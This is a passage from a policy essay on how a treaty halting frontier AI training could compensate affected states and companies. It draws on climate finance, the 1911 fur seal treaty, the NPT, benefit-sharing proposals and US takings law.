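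The Baku decision encourages developing countries to contribute voluntarily, without changing their legal status. China already does so, and told the 2024 summit that it had provided and mobilised 177 billion yuan, about $24 billion, for other developing countries since 2016. It evidently objects less to spending the money than to being obliged to spend it, since an obligation could grow and others could hold China to it.

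By contrast, the UN General Assembly revises each member's share of UN dues every three years. The share starts from the member's portion of world income over several recent years, with reductions for debt and low income per person and a ceiling of 22 percent. China's share has risen from less than 1 percent in 1992 to 20 percent now, and the change did not require amending the UN Charter.

### What governments agreed in November 2026

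The list has also lost its largest economy, the United States. The US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, took effect on 27 January 2026 (Schonhardt, *So long, Paris*, 2026). Weeks earlier, the administration had announced that the country would also leave the 1992 convention, a decision the UN's climate chief criticised in *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (UNFCCC, 2026).

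The $300 billion goal stayed the same after the United States left, and no rule determines who should make up the difference. A scale setting each donor's share would at least have shown the size of the problem. If the United States had owed 46 percent, each remaining donor would have had to pay about 85 percent more to keep the total the same. They would surely have refused, so a scale cannot make up for the loss of such a large payer. This is a serious worry for a halt because the Scher draft names only two payers, and one is the United States.

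Other donors have been cutting too. Most of their multi-year pledges expired in 2025. Only five countries have made new ones, and the United Kingdom is the only major donor among them. *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* (Gabbatiss, 2026) calculated that public pledges for the coming years total about $12 billion a year, down from about $40 billion. Governments may still spend more than they have pledged, as some did before 2025. But *COP31* (Lottje, 2026) reports that the European Union announced before the November summit that it would block any new commitments there.

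That summit, COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November without an overall political agreement, according to Reuters' *Countries react as COP31 climate talks collapse* (2026). The final dispute was mainly about fossil fuels. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) explains that the EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected a text that did not clearly refer to curbing fossil fuels. The text did not clearly promise more finance either. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), writing for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that sides with developing countries, blame the EU for the collapse in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*.

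Governments adopted a separate decision on finance after removing nearly everything they disagreed about. Carbon Brief's *NEW* (2026), an update from the talks, reports that an eleven-page draft contained 123 sets of square brackets, which mark disputed wording. The conference president replaced it with a two-page text that left out developing countries' demand for burden sharing among rich countries and developed countries' demand for a wider "contributor base".

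The adopted decision sets up talks for 2027 and 2028. Governments will submit their views, hold workshops and receive annual reports from two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. According to *Climate finance work programme successfully secured over 2027-2028* (Palmuu, 2026), developing countries regard the decision as a victory because some rich countries had wanted no decision. The talks must be "non-punitive and non-prescriptive", so they are unlikely to assign any country a share of the cost, and governments will still be discussing how to divide it nearly two decades after Copenhagen.

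Climate finance passed $100 billion despite the dispute, and a demand for exact shares in 2009 might have produced no promise at all. A vague total can be enough when recipients would rather have some help than none. But a state deciding whether to stop training could instead keep training, so it would want to know in advance who would owe it what.

### Oil exporters' claims for lost sales

Most climate finance helps countries build or repair something. Oil exporters have also asked for help with the sales they expect to lose because other countries have decided that oil is dangerous. That loss is much closer to the one a halted AI developer would face.

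Countries that depend heavily on income from fossil fuels secured treaty language early. Article 4.8 of the 1992 UN climate convention requires governments to give "full consideration" to actions, including funding and insurance, that would meet developing countries' needs arising from climate change or from "response measures", meaning policies to limit it. The article mentions fossil-fuel-dependent countries by category, and under Article 4.10 governments are also to take such economies into account when carrying out their commitments.

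During the negotiations for the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, Saudi Arabia and other members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, proposed a compensation fund. They secured a clause listing funding and insurance among the issues for governments to consider. A forum on response measures followed in 2011 and a committee of experts in 2018. No government has ever had to pay for an exporter's lost oil sales. At COP31, according to Chatterjee and Kung, governments could not agree on a decision about the forum.

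The exporters' claims were weak, partly because their income rose over the period in which they said they were losing money. Oil cost about $20 a barrel in 1992 and averaged more than $100 from 2011 to 2013. They could only be losing money compared with a baseline in which no country had a climate policy. They also antagonized poorer countries. Article 4.8 covers climate damage and response measures in the same sentence, and Saudi Arabia used this to hold up help with climate damage until there was progress on response measures.

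The oil exporters' greatest weakness was that nobody needed their consent. A country that wants to burn less oil can tax petrol or subsidise electric cars without asking Saudi Arabia. The chip-making economies would have a similar problem in a halt but more leverage, because a halt would be hard to enforce if ASML and TSMC sold freely to countries outside it. Even so, a promise to give these economies' losses "full consideration" would be worth very little to them.

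### Ecuador's offer to leave its oil in the ground

In 2007 Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, offered not to extract the oil under part of Yasuní National Park if other countries paid Ecuador about half the income it would give up. The park is in the Amazon, has some of the richest wildlife on Earth and is home to Indigenous people who avoid contact with outsiders. The three oil fields there, known together as ITT, held about 846 million barrels, around a fifth of the country's reserves.

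Ecuador asked for $3.6 billion over 13 years, or about $4.30 a barrel. It estimated that leaving the oil in the ground would avoid 407 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, which works out to about $9 a tonne, roughly half what companies in the European Union were paying for emission permits in 2010. That year, the UN Development Programme and Ecuador opened a trust fund for the money. The fund would invest contributions in renewable energy and spend the returns on conservation and social programmes. Each large contributor would get a certificate for the amount it paid, which Ecuador would have to refund if it ever drilled.

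By August 2013 the fund had received about $13 million, less than half a percent of the target, and pledges totalled around $116 million. Correa cancelled the scheme, saying the world had failed Ecuador. The state oil company began pumping in 2016.

Ecuador's scheme assigned no country a share, so each could wait for the others. Contributors also got nothing they could use. Ecuador had hoped that European companies could submit its certificates in place of emission permits, but the EU never allowed it. Refrigerant factories that burned HFC-23 had a less attractive cause but earned far more, because their buyers could count the credits towards legal targets. The comparison suggests that a halt fund needs payers who are obliged to pay or who get something specific in return.

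Donors also had reasonable doubts. Correa kept preparing to drill, and in January 2010 he publicly attacked the terms his team had negotiated, after which his foreign minister resigned. A future president who wanted the oil would have had to refund the donors without interest, which was a weak penalty. Other producers might have sold more oil to the same customers, cancelling part of the climate benefit. Germany had been the most promising donor, but its development minister, Dirk Niebel, refused to contribute, partly because he feared that other countries would also ask to be paid to leave their oil in the ground.

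The fixed price was another problem. Ecuador had asked for $3.6 billion, half of its expected loss, but oil then became more expensive. In 2013 the government valued the oil at about $18 billion, five times the requested sum. A fixed payment for a halt to AI training could also end up covering a smaller share of a country's loss if the value of training rose.

In 2023 about 59 percent of Ecuador's voters chose to end drilling in those fields with no foreign payment on offer, though closing the wells has been slow. A fund that had paid Ecuador $3.6 billion would have paid for something its voters later wanted anyway. Anyone compensating a state for an AI halt would likewise not know whether public pressure would have led that state to stop without payment.

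### Paying without accepting blame

Rich countries were more willing to discuss payments for climate damage once they had a guarantee that paying would not imply liability. In climate talks, "loss and damage" means harm that countries can't prevent by cutting emissions or adapting, such as a flooded village. The Paris Agreement devotes Article 8 to it, but at American insistence, the accompanying decision adds that the article "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation".

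Seven years later, in 2022, governments agreed to create a fund for loss and damage. The fund issued its first call for proposals in 2025 (Hong, 2026, *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance*). Donors have no obligation to contribute, and the sums are small compared with the damage. Carbon Brief found that a $20 million claim by Nepal would cover only 0.7 percent of the cost of its recent floods. The disclaimer made the fund politically possible but left recipients with no right to any particular amount.

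The Paris wording prevents claimants from relying on Article 8, but it leaves other grounds for liability open. In 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that a state that breaches its climate obligations may owe compensation under general international law.

A standby agreement would need a disclaimer that protects both the governments that pay and those that are paid. Governments that pay may not want to concede that a developer has a right to train dangerous models, and a government that accepts the money may not want to concede that its companies were endangering everyone. People harmed by an existing model could use that second admission in court. The treaty could say that payment implies neither. Unlike the Paris decision, it could still make payment compulsory, because a state can owe money under a treaty without having done anything wrong.

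### Four ways to divide the bill for a halt

The simplest way to divide the compensation for a halt among countries would be to use the UN's scale for dues. Governments already accept that scale for other purposes, it follows national income, and no new body would have to calculate it. But it doesn't reflect who gains or loses from a halt. Brazil pays UN dues and Taiwan, which is not a member, pays none, although Taiwan's economy has far more at stake in AI.

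Alternatively, states could pay in proportion to their computing capacity. This resembles the principle that polluters should pay, since large clusters create the danger. Owners would have a reason to hide chips from the fund's assessors, but if the fund also paid compensation per chip, they would have a reason to declare too many. If the treaty used the same inventory to set contributions and compensation, these incentives would largely cancel out.

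A levy on permitted AI use would raise money from the customers of existing models. If companies sold $300 billion of AI services a year during a halt, a 5 percent levy would raise $15 billion a year without each national parliament voting on a contribution. It would also recover some of the extra profit that companies might earn while no new rivals could appear. But the losses would begin as soon as training stopped, and the levy would take time to collect. People who ran openly released models on their own machines would mostly escape it.

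Income from a levy can also collapse. The UN's Adaptation Fund used to receive 2 percent of the carbon credits from the CDM, the scheme that paid the refrigerant factories. The price of a credit fell from more than $20 in 2008 to less than $1 in 2013. The fund now relies on voluntary contributions (Eckstein 2026, *Multilateral climate funds*), and Lottje reports that it can barely approve new programmes.

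The last option is to charge each state according to how much it gains from the halt. Economists would find this attractive, but a state's gain depends on how much it fears advanced AI, and a state that expects a bill will play down its fear. A rule could use population as a proxy for gain, on the grounds that every life saved counts equally. India would then owe about four times as much as the United States, which no Indian government would accept. Using national income instead would bring the shares close to the UN scale again.

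The table compares the UN scale with shares based on computing capacity. In its example, the United States, China and Germany have to raise $48 billion, and the fund pays all of it back to them in proportion to the computing capacity they stop using for training. Their rounded UN rates are 22, 20 and 6 percent, which add up to 48, so each percentage point equals $1 billion. The computing shares of 80, 17.5 and 2.5 percent are invented.

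| Amounts in $ billion | Pays on the UN scale | Pays by computing capacity | Receives | Net result on the UN scale | Net result by computing capacity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| United States | 22.0 | 38.4 | 38.4 | +16.4 | 0 |
| China | 20.0 | 8.4 | 8.4 | −11.6 | 0 |
| Germany | 6.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | −4.8 | 0 |

If contributions follow the UN scale, China and Germany together pay the United States $16.4 billion. If they follow computing capacity, every country gets back exactly what it put in, so the fund compensates nobody. A scale that charges the largest owners of AI chips can therefore help only other parties, such as chip makers or companies that own little hardware.

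### When the richest states lose the most

Both the ozone fund and climate finance move money from richer countries to poorer ones. This made them easier to defend, even to taxpayers who disliked the cost. In a halt, the United States would probably have both the largest losses and the largest economy. If compensation were based on losses and all other countries contributed, poorer and weaker countries would pay the strongest one.

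Weaker states have paid a stronger one for protection before. The 1991 war against Iraq cost the United States about $61 billion, and its allies, mainly Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Japan and Germany, paid about $54 billion of that. They could not have provided the protection themselves. But they were rich, the war was short, and they were covering documented expenses rather than profits that American companies might have earned. A few wealthy states that fear advanced AI might make a similar payment. India and Nigeria seem very unlikely to, after years of arguing that rich countries owe them money.

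The United States would also be one of the largest beneficiaries. If a catastrophe would cost the country a full year's output, or roughly $30 trillion, a halt that lowered its probability by one percentage point would be worth about $300 billion to Americans. A government that accepted such an estimate would have good reason to stop without payment. One that thought the risk was negligible would want compensation, but its allies could reasonably ask why its doubts should oblige them to pay.

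Payments might instead pass only between the two leading states. Under the half-the-difference rule, China would pay the United States $15 billion, because the hardware losses in the table are $38.4 billion for the United States and $8.4 billion for China. China could afford this, and it would benefit because the American lead would stop growing. But Chinese leaders would have to explain why they were paying a rival to stop a race they hoped to win, and an American president would have to explain why the country had accepted so little money for its lead.

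The United States and China may find it more practical to waive their claims against each other. Each would bear its own losses in return for the other halting training, as is usual in arms control treaties. The United States would give up more, so it might demand something other than cash from China. The two could then jointly compensate the smaller states whose cooperation they need, including the chip-making economies. The Scher draft funds its regular budget in a similar way.

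Washington and Beijing would still disagree about how to divide the cost. Suppose the smaller states' losses came to $20 billion. If the two split that in proportion to their UN dues, the United States would pay about $10.5 billion and China $9.5 billion. If they used the computing shares from the table, the United States would pay $16.4 billion and China $3.6 billion. Each would prefer the scale under which it paid less. The $5.9 billion difference is enough to argue over but small compared with what either state expects from AI, and they could average the two scales or fix a percentage in advance. The dispute would be less of a risk to the smaller states if the treaty made the United States and China both liable for the full $20 billion until they agreed on a split.

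## Choosing between money, access to AI and a share of later gains

Whoever owes compensation can offer something other than cash. A state with large data centres might prefer to offer computing time, and a state that expects to grow rich from AI after the halt might prefer to promise a share of those gains. Both are forms of benefit-sharing, which means sharing the gains from AI with other states, including money and access to AI systems or computing power.

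*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) sorts what a state or company could share into the inputs to AI (chips, data and engineers), the finished systems, and the profits. It also identifies three motives for sharing: to speed up growth in poorer countries, to help those countries develop technology on their own terms, and to win support for leading states' policies, such as safety rules or export controls. Cash probably does most for growth, while chips and trained engineers do more for a country that wants its own industry. A leading state that wants lasting support has reason to offer something it can stop supplying.

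### What each form costs and whether the giver can withdraw it

| Form | Cost to the giver during a halt | Can the giver withdraw it? | Danger of spreading capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | The full amount | Not once paid | Low, though cash can buy chips |
| Online access to existing models | Running costs and lost sales | Yes, immediately | Moderate, through misuse |
| Time on the giver's computers | Running costs and lost rent | Yes, immediately | Moderate, if monitored |
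| Chips shipped abroad | The price of the chips | Only if the recipient cooperates | High without inspection |
| Copies of a model | Little to copy, but lost sales | No | High |
| A share of gains after the halt | Nothing until the halt ends | Only by breaking the promise | Low |

Recipients can spend cash on anything, including AI, so they may prefer it to computing time that costs the giver the same amount. Taxpayers in the giving country may not share that preference. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7 percent of national income in 2023.

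Access to AI could cost less to provide during a halt than list prices suggest, because clusters that used to train models would be partly idle. In January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month worldwide, at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. At that price, a million subscriptions would have cost a donor $240 million a year. The owner of an idle cluster has already paid for the chips, and running 100,000 H100s for a year takes roughly $100 million of electricity, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip with cooling and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

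One payment could therefore help two parties harmed by the halt. A fund could rent an idle cluster from an American developer, covering some of its hardware loss, and give the computing time to Brazil, which the halt would prevent from building a frontier AI industry. This would work less well if paying customers wanted the same chips, or if the recipients could not get online. About a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access, according to Dennis and colleagues.

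The giver can switch off online access if the recipient starts a forbidden training run. But it can also threaten to do so during an unrelated quarrel, when the recipient's hospitals and tax offices may depend on the model. Dennis and colleagues warn that benefit-sharing could become a tool of coercion in this way. A recipient with physical chips is safer from such threats, but chips are more dangerous during a halt because the recipient could use them to train models. At the speed given in the Scher draft treaty, 1,000 H100s could reach its ceiling for a training run in under two weeks. Computing time in a monitored data centre carries less risk, because the operator can check whether a customer seems to be training a model.

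A drafter should also compare each offer with what the recipient had before. Dennis and colleagues describe how leading states could impose new trade controls and then offer to relax them in return for concessions. If a country could buy AI chips freely before the treaty, letting it buy them under supervision afterwards is not compensation. Access to a commercial model is valuable only to the extent that the model is better than those anyone can download. By early 2025, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's open Llama models, hundreds of millions of times in total.

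### Sharing benefits and sharing power

Benefit-sharing leaves the balance of power between giver and recipient roughly as it was, while power-sharing changes it. Monitored access to a model is benefit-sharing, whereas giving the recipient the model itself, offensive military technology or a veto over the giver's next system is power-sharing. Money can be either, since a modest grant has little effect on the balance of power but a large, irrevocable stake in the AI industry might change it a great deal.

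The distinction matters most if one state must give up its frontier programme while another continues. Suppose the United States asked China to stop but kept training its own models. China would worry that the American lead would eventually grow so large that Washington could break its promises without consequences. Grants and subscriptions would not reduce that risk, so China might demand some control over the American programme.

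A halt that binds both states largely removes this worry until training resumes. A state that is behind may care less about its payment than about who decides when the halt ends and who may train first. India or France could value a seat alongside the United States and China on the Scher draft's Executive Council more than a grant, and the seat would cost the other parties no money.

Sharing technology could also make the restart more dangerous. Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition in which helping a lagging state narrows the gap and leads it to join a race it would otherwise have avoided. A halt postpones that race, but a recipient that spent the halt learning from advanced models and building its workforce might enter with a much better chance of winning. Cash for schools or roads carries less of this risk.

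### Proposals that assume AI will keep advancing

Most benefit-sharing proposals aim to make regulated development acceptable to countries that might otherwise ignore the rules. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their frontier AI, share its benefits, and deny chips and cloud computing to states that refuse to join. The benefits would compensate members for the burden of regulation, and the states that gain most from AI would have to contribute. Recipients could choose from options including subsidised models, help with adapting them, dedicated computing capacity, training and cash.

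O'Keefe adds that a state should not be able to collect chips or models and then leave the agreement with them. India's nuclear program illustrates the risk. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both for peaceful purposes. India used plutonium from that reactor in its 1974 nuclear test.

The same bargain appears in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). States without certified regulation could not import advanced chips, while a partnership of the United States and its allies might carry out frontier training. CNAS (2025), a Washington security policy research group, recommends developing useful AI applications and sharing them with other countries, partly to reduce those countries' demand for their own frontier computing. This would suit a halt fairly well because applications can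 run on existing models, although CNAS wants to preserve the American lead.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose something closer to a halt in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Under their conditional treaty, public safety institutes would audit models above a computing threshold, and governments would have to pause development of any model that posed an unacceptable risk. They discuss a joint research programme, benefit-sharing and trade privileges as inducements to join. They consider the last two the most promising, citing research that found treaties worked better when they dealt with trade or finance and included enforcement. But their recommended provisions include no payment to a developer whose model is paused.

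None of these proposals was written for a halt. Countries that accept regulation under O'Keefe's plan can expect better models every year, but under a halt they would get only the models that already exist. A joint laboratory for training advanced systems would have to close, as other such laboratories would. Trade privileges would remain, since members could still sell each other chips and AI services.

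### What is left to share during a halt

A halt reduces the gains that would pay for the compensation. Suppose AI companies earn $100 billion a year in profit when the halt begins, and that without it their profits would grow by 50 percent a year. If a treaty promised other states a tenth of those profits, their share after five years would be about $76 billion a year without the halt, but $10 billion if the halt kept profits at $100 billion. The more growth the halt prevents, the larger the recipients' losses are likely to be compared with the money available to compensate them.

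A fund that owns AI shares would also lose value just when it needed money, because a halt would lower the price of those shares. Dennis and colleagues discuss one such proposal, an AI Growth Bond, in which a public body would buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends internationally. This insures people against AI that advances quickly and makes its owners rich. But if a halt cut a company's value from $100 billion to $40 billion, a 10 percent stake would fall from $10 billion to $4 billion. A fund meant to pay for a halt should mostly hold assets that would keep their value, such as government bonds.

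The giver could instead promise a share of what AI earns after the halt. This costs nothing at first, but recipients would discount it heavily, and it would be worth nothing if the halt never ended. At a discount rate of 10 percent, $10 billion due in five years is worth $6.2 billion today, and the same sum due in 20 years is worth $1.5 billion.

A share of later gains would also give its owner a reason to end the halt early. A government paid for each month of the halt would have some interest in continuing it, while one that had to wait for profits from new models would want training to resume, perhaps before anyone could show that it was safe. If a treaty used such shares, it would be wise to give the decision to restart training to people who do not hold them.

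### The Windfall Clause

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and other researchers proposed a Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would commit in advance to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as a substantial fraction of world output. A company should find this easier to promise early, when it probably will not have to pay and can still improve its reputation by agreeing. Dennis and colleagues add that companies are more likely to keep the promise if it is legally binding from the start.

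World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so a clause that took 20 percent of profits above 1 percent of world output would apply only to profits above $1.2 trillion. A company that made a profit of $2 trillion would owe $160 billion, but one that made $20 billion, like the hypothetical developer whose next model the halt cancelled, would owe nothing. A halt would keep companies from training the models most likely to produce such large profits, so the clause would almost certainly yield nothing while the halt lasted.

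The clause would also take money from successful AI companies and give it to the rest of the world. This could help poorer countries after training resumed, but it would not compensate the companies that stopped training, which would be among the largest losers from a halt. A modified clause could apply to the extra profit that a company makes because the halt keeps out new rivals. If this increased its annual profit from $5 billion to $8 billion, a 50 percent charge on the extra $3 billion would raise $1.5 billion.

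OpenAI's experience suggests that a promise to share profits above a high threshold can be abandoned before profits reach it. The company once capped its investors' returns and promised everything above the cap to its non-profit parent. Dennis and colleagues reported in early 2025 that OpenAI planned to drop this model to attract investors. It did so later that year, and the non-profit received about a quarter of the company's shares instead. Ordinary shares give the non-profit a claim at any level of profit, but a smaller one than under the old model if profits become enormous.

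### How four countries divided the fur seals

Fur seals breed on a few islands in the North Pacific and spend much of the year at sea. By 1911 hunters were killing them in open water faster than they could breed. The United States owned the largest breeding grounds, on the Pribilof Islands off Alaska, and Russia and Japan owned smaller ones. The United States had banned sealing at sea in 1897 and Russia also prohibited it, so most of the hunters who would have to stop were Canadian and Japanese.

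In July 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain, which signed for Canada, agreed to stop hunting fur seals at sea. Only Indigenous hunters could continue, using small canoes and no firearms. In return, the United States and Russia would each give 15 percent of the skins taken on their islands to Canada and 15 percent to Japan. Japan would give 10 percent of its own skins to each of the other three, so each country with seal islands would keep 70 percent of its skins.

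Britain had also wanted cash for the Canadian hunters' losses. According to *The North Pacific Sealing Convention*, a 1911 editorial in the American Journal of International Law, the United States refused to pay for the end of a business that had stopped making money and would eventually have wiped out the seals. Chandler Anderson, who signed the treaty for the United States, sat on the journal's board, so the editorial is probably well informed but not neutral.

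The Americans also insisted on the right to suspend all commercial killing on their islands. Canada and Japan could then have given up hunting for a percentage of nothing, much as states could give up AI training for a share of profits that the halt prevents. *The Fur Seal Treaty of 1911* (1911) dealt with this through several rules for the American herd:

- The United States paid Canada's side and Japan $200,000 each at the start, and could recover the money by keeping some of their later skins.
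- Each was entitled to at least 1,000 skins a year, even if that exceeded 15 percent.
- If the United States stopped all commercial killing, it owed each of them $10,000 a year, which it could later recover in skins with 4 percent interest.
- If the herd fell below 100,000 animals, it could suspend both skins and payments.

The first payment was a loan against future skins, so the United States could say that it had not paid anyone to stop. The minimum of 1,000 skins applied whenever the harvest was below about 6,700.

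The United States used its right to suspend the harvest. NOAA's *North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911*, a history by the US ocean agency, says that in 1912 Congress banned sealing for five years. The Fish and Wildlife Service's *International Fur Seal Treaty Negotiated 50 Years Ago* (1961) adds that islanders still killed 2,500 to 3,500 seals a year for food. When the commercial harvest resumed in 1918, it produced 34,890 skins. Canada and Japan were each due about 5,200 of them, before deductions for the money they had already received. The Pribilof herd grew from about 132,000 animals in 1910 to 1.5 million by 1961.

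The treaty lasted thirty years, ending in October 1941, a year after Japan gave notice that it would leave. Japan explained that the seals had recovered and were seriously damaging its fisheries, according to Herrington's *U.S. participation in conservation of international fishery resources*. This may not have been the whole reason, since relations between Japan and the United States were collapsing anyway. But the complaint points to a gap in the formula, which divided the skins and ignored the fish that the growing herd ate.

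The four countries signed a similar treaty in 1957, with the Soviet Union in Russia's place. Japan had by then lost its seal island to the Soviet Union, so it only received shares. Japan and Canada each got 15 percent of both the American and the Soviet harvest. The new treaty also kept a minimum herd size. The Soviet Union could suspend killing and sharing if its Commander Islands herd fell below 50,000, according to the treaty text in a Marine Mammal Commission compendium. The treaty expired in 1984.

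### What an AI treaty could count

A percentage suited the seal treaty because nobody in 1911 knew how far the herd would recover. A fixed payment of 1,000 skins a year would have been too much if the seals had died out and far too little by 1918. With a percentage, the parties did not have to forecast the harvest, renegotiate after each good year, or estimate what Canadian hunters would have earned without the treaty.

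Sharing gains was easier under the seal treaty than it would be under an AI treaty, because ending the hunt at sea increased the number of skins to divide. Stopping AI training reduces the gains, at least until training resumes. A percentage also depends on how much the giver has rather than on how much the recipient has lost. Canada lost its right to hunt at sea immediately, but its percentage produced nothing for the first few years, so Canada depended on the advance.

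The sharing worked partly because the skins were easy to count and value. Government employees killed the seals on a few islands, and buyers in London set a market price. The treaty gave recipients 15 percent "gross in number and value", so the United States could not subtract its expenses or give them only the worst skins. An umpire would settle disputes about the value of skins the United States kept as repayment.

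Company profits are much harder to count. Suppose an AI company takes in $300 billion and makes a profit of $20 billion. A 15 percent share of its profit and a 1 percent share of its revenue would both pay $3 billion. If the company spends another $20 billion on data centres and can deduct the full cost at once, the profit share pays nothing, while the revenue share still pays $3 billion. A share of revenue would therefore be safer for recipients as a claim on gains after the halt, though it would also take money from companies making losses.

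During the halt, computing time would be the closest equivalent to the sealskins that countries shared under the 1911 fur seal treaty. Inspectors already monitoring declared clusters could count the chips and record the hours they ran. An AI treaty could give poorer members 5 percent of those hours for permitted uses. Their allocation would grow with the world's monitored capacity, and nobody would have to predict what an hour of computing would be worth in ten years. The treaty would have to require a fair mix of chips, or owners would offer only their oldest ones.

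The giver must also control what it promises. The American government managed the seal harvest itself, but private companies own most of the country's AI chips. To provide computing time, Washington would have to rent it from these companies, tax them or require them by law to supply it.

An AI treaty could also copy the seal treaty's advance. The parties that expected to gain most after the halt would pay the others at activation and recover the money from the others' later shares. At the seal treaty's 4 percent interest, the amount owed on a $1 billion advance would grow to about $2.2 billion over 20 years. If training never resumed, the parties that paid the advance would lose their money, so they would probably agree only to a small advance or a short halt. Russia and Japan protected the recipients of their shares by promising to kill at least 5 percent of their seals each year after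 the first five years. An AI treaty could not safely include a similar promise, because it would oblige states to resume training on a fixed date even if they did not know how to do it safely.

### A promise of access without amounts

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 offered access in much vaguer terms. Most members gave up nuclear weapons, and Article IV recognised their "inalienable right" to civilian nuclear energy. It also committed members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, but did not specify how much equipment, who had to supply it, or at what price.

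After India's 1974 nuclear test, the main supplier countries agreed to restrict exports of the most sensitive technology, especially technology for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium. Developing countries complained at later review conferences that these controls broke the Article IV promise. The suppliers replied that the article covers only peaceful uses and that they had to prevent the spread of weapons. Iran has long cited Article IV in defence of its enrichment programme. The article's wording cannot settle these disputes, because "fullest possible" depends on how much risk the supplier thinks it can accept.

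Money has been another grievance. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries with nuclear medicine, agriculture and power, but it pays for much of this work from voluntary contributions. O'Keefe notes that some people in the Global South feel such programmes have fallen short of their aims. Dennis and colleagues write that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's lasting inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear states has become more contentious.

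In 2008 the suppliers also exempted India from their ban on nuclear trade with countries that do not accept full international inspection. India had never joined the treaty, yet it could now buy reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons. States that had given up the option of nuclear weapons in return for access to the technology had reason to feel cheated. Even so, nearly every country remains a member and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, probably because members value the security the treaty gives them more than the technology.

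A halt treaty could avoid some of these disputes by promising a specific amount of computing time, such as 10 million H100-hours a year, which about 1,140 chips running continuously can supply. The treaty could list the permitted uses in advance, so that a supplier could not withhold access by citing a new danger. It could also reserve the supply for members to prevent the supplier from selling the same access to outsiders.

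A promised benefit can become worthless even if its quantity is fixed. Article V of the nuclear treaty promised members the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which some engineers then hoped to use for digging canals and harbours. The idea proved impractical, and the members got nothing in its place. Computing time could lose its value if cheaper chips became plentiful, or if free models could do the same work on a laptop. O'Keefe's menu offers some protection, provided the treaty also sets a minimum cash value for each option and lets the recipient switch to cash.

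## Compensating companies under national and investment law

Private companies own most of the chips, models and data centres that a halt would affect, but they would not be parties to the treaty. Even if the United States and China waived their claims against each other, American developers could still sue their own government. If a fund paid the US government $10 billion, the government might keep the money instead of passing it on to the companies. What a company can claim depends mainly on the law of the country where its assets are, although foreign owners can sometimes also use investment treaties.

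The American government must follow its constitution even when it acts under a treaty. In 1981, it agreed to end American companies' lawsuits against Iran and send their claims to a new tribunal in The Hague, in exchange for the release of 52 American hostages. An engineering company that was suing Iran challenged the deal. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court let the deal go ahead, but ruled that the company could still ask a federal court for compensation if the deal took its property. AI companies could presumably do the same after a halt.

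### What counts as property

The Takings Clause requires the US government to pay when it seizes private property or regulates it so severely that the regulation amounts to a seizure. No court has applied the clause to a halt to AI training, but older cases suggest how judges might treat a ban on large training runs or an order to destroy chips or move them into monitored facilities.

Chips and data centres are plainly property, but it is less obvious whether model weights, the numbers set during training, are too. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that companies mostly protect weights as trade secrets, because copyright requires a human author and patents suit few of the improvements behind AI progress. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property under the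 Takings Clause.

A developer that is stopped from training a model loses only expected profit, because it has no weights to own yet. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling eagle feathers and called lost profit "a slender reed upon which to rest a takings claim". An American court would almost certainly award the hypothetical developer none of the $20 billion it hoped to earn from its next model.

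Suppliers and customers would have no stronger claim to compensation. During the First World War, the US government requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output, and a customer with a contract to buy some of it cheaply lost its expected profit. The Supreme Court refused compensation in 1923 because the government had taken the steel, not the contract. A chip maker that loses orders because its customers may no longer train models would have an even weaker case, since the government would not have taken the chips either.

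Monitoring might give developers a claim to compensation that the training ban does not. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information. If foreign inspectors learned how an American company trains its models and told its rivals, the company could argue that its government had given away a trade secret.

### Seizing, moving and destroying chips

Compensation can depend on whether the government takes control of a company's property, as two cases from the Second World War show. In 1942 the US government ordered gold mines to close so that miners and equipment could go to more useful work. The next year it took over coal mines to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court awarded compensation to a coal company in 1951 but refused it to gold companies in 1958, because the government had never taken possession of their mines. A ban on large training runs resembles the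 gold order because the developer would keep its chips but lose one use of them. Unlike the gold companies, it could still use its property for other purposes.

An order to move chips could be treated as a taking of property or as ordinary regulation. If officials take ownership or control of the chips, the government will have to pay their market value. The US Supreme Court confirmed in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, that this rule covers movable goods as well as land. If the owner keeps the chips and can still rent them out from a monitored building, the order looks more like ordinary regulation, and the owner might recover nothing, not even the cost of the move.

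Keeping inspectors on site could also count as a taking. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled that California had taken property by letting union organisers onto farms for three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court made an exception for access that the government requires in return for a permit. A halt law would therefore be safer if it required a licence to operate a large cluster and made inspection a condition of the licence.

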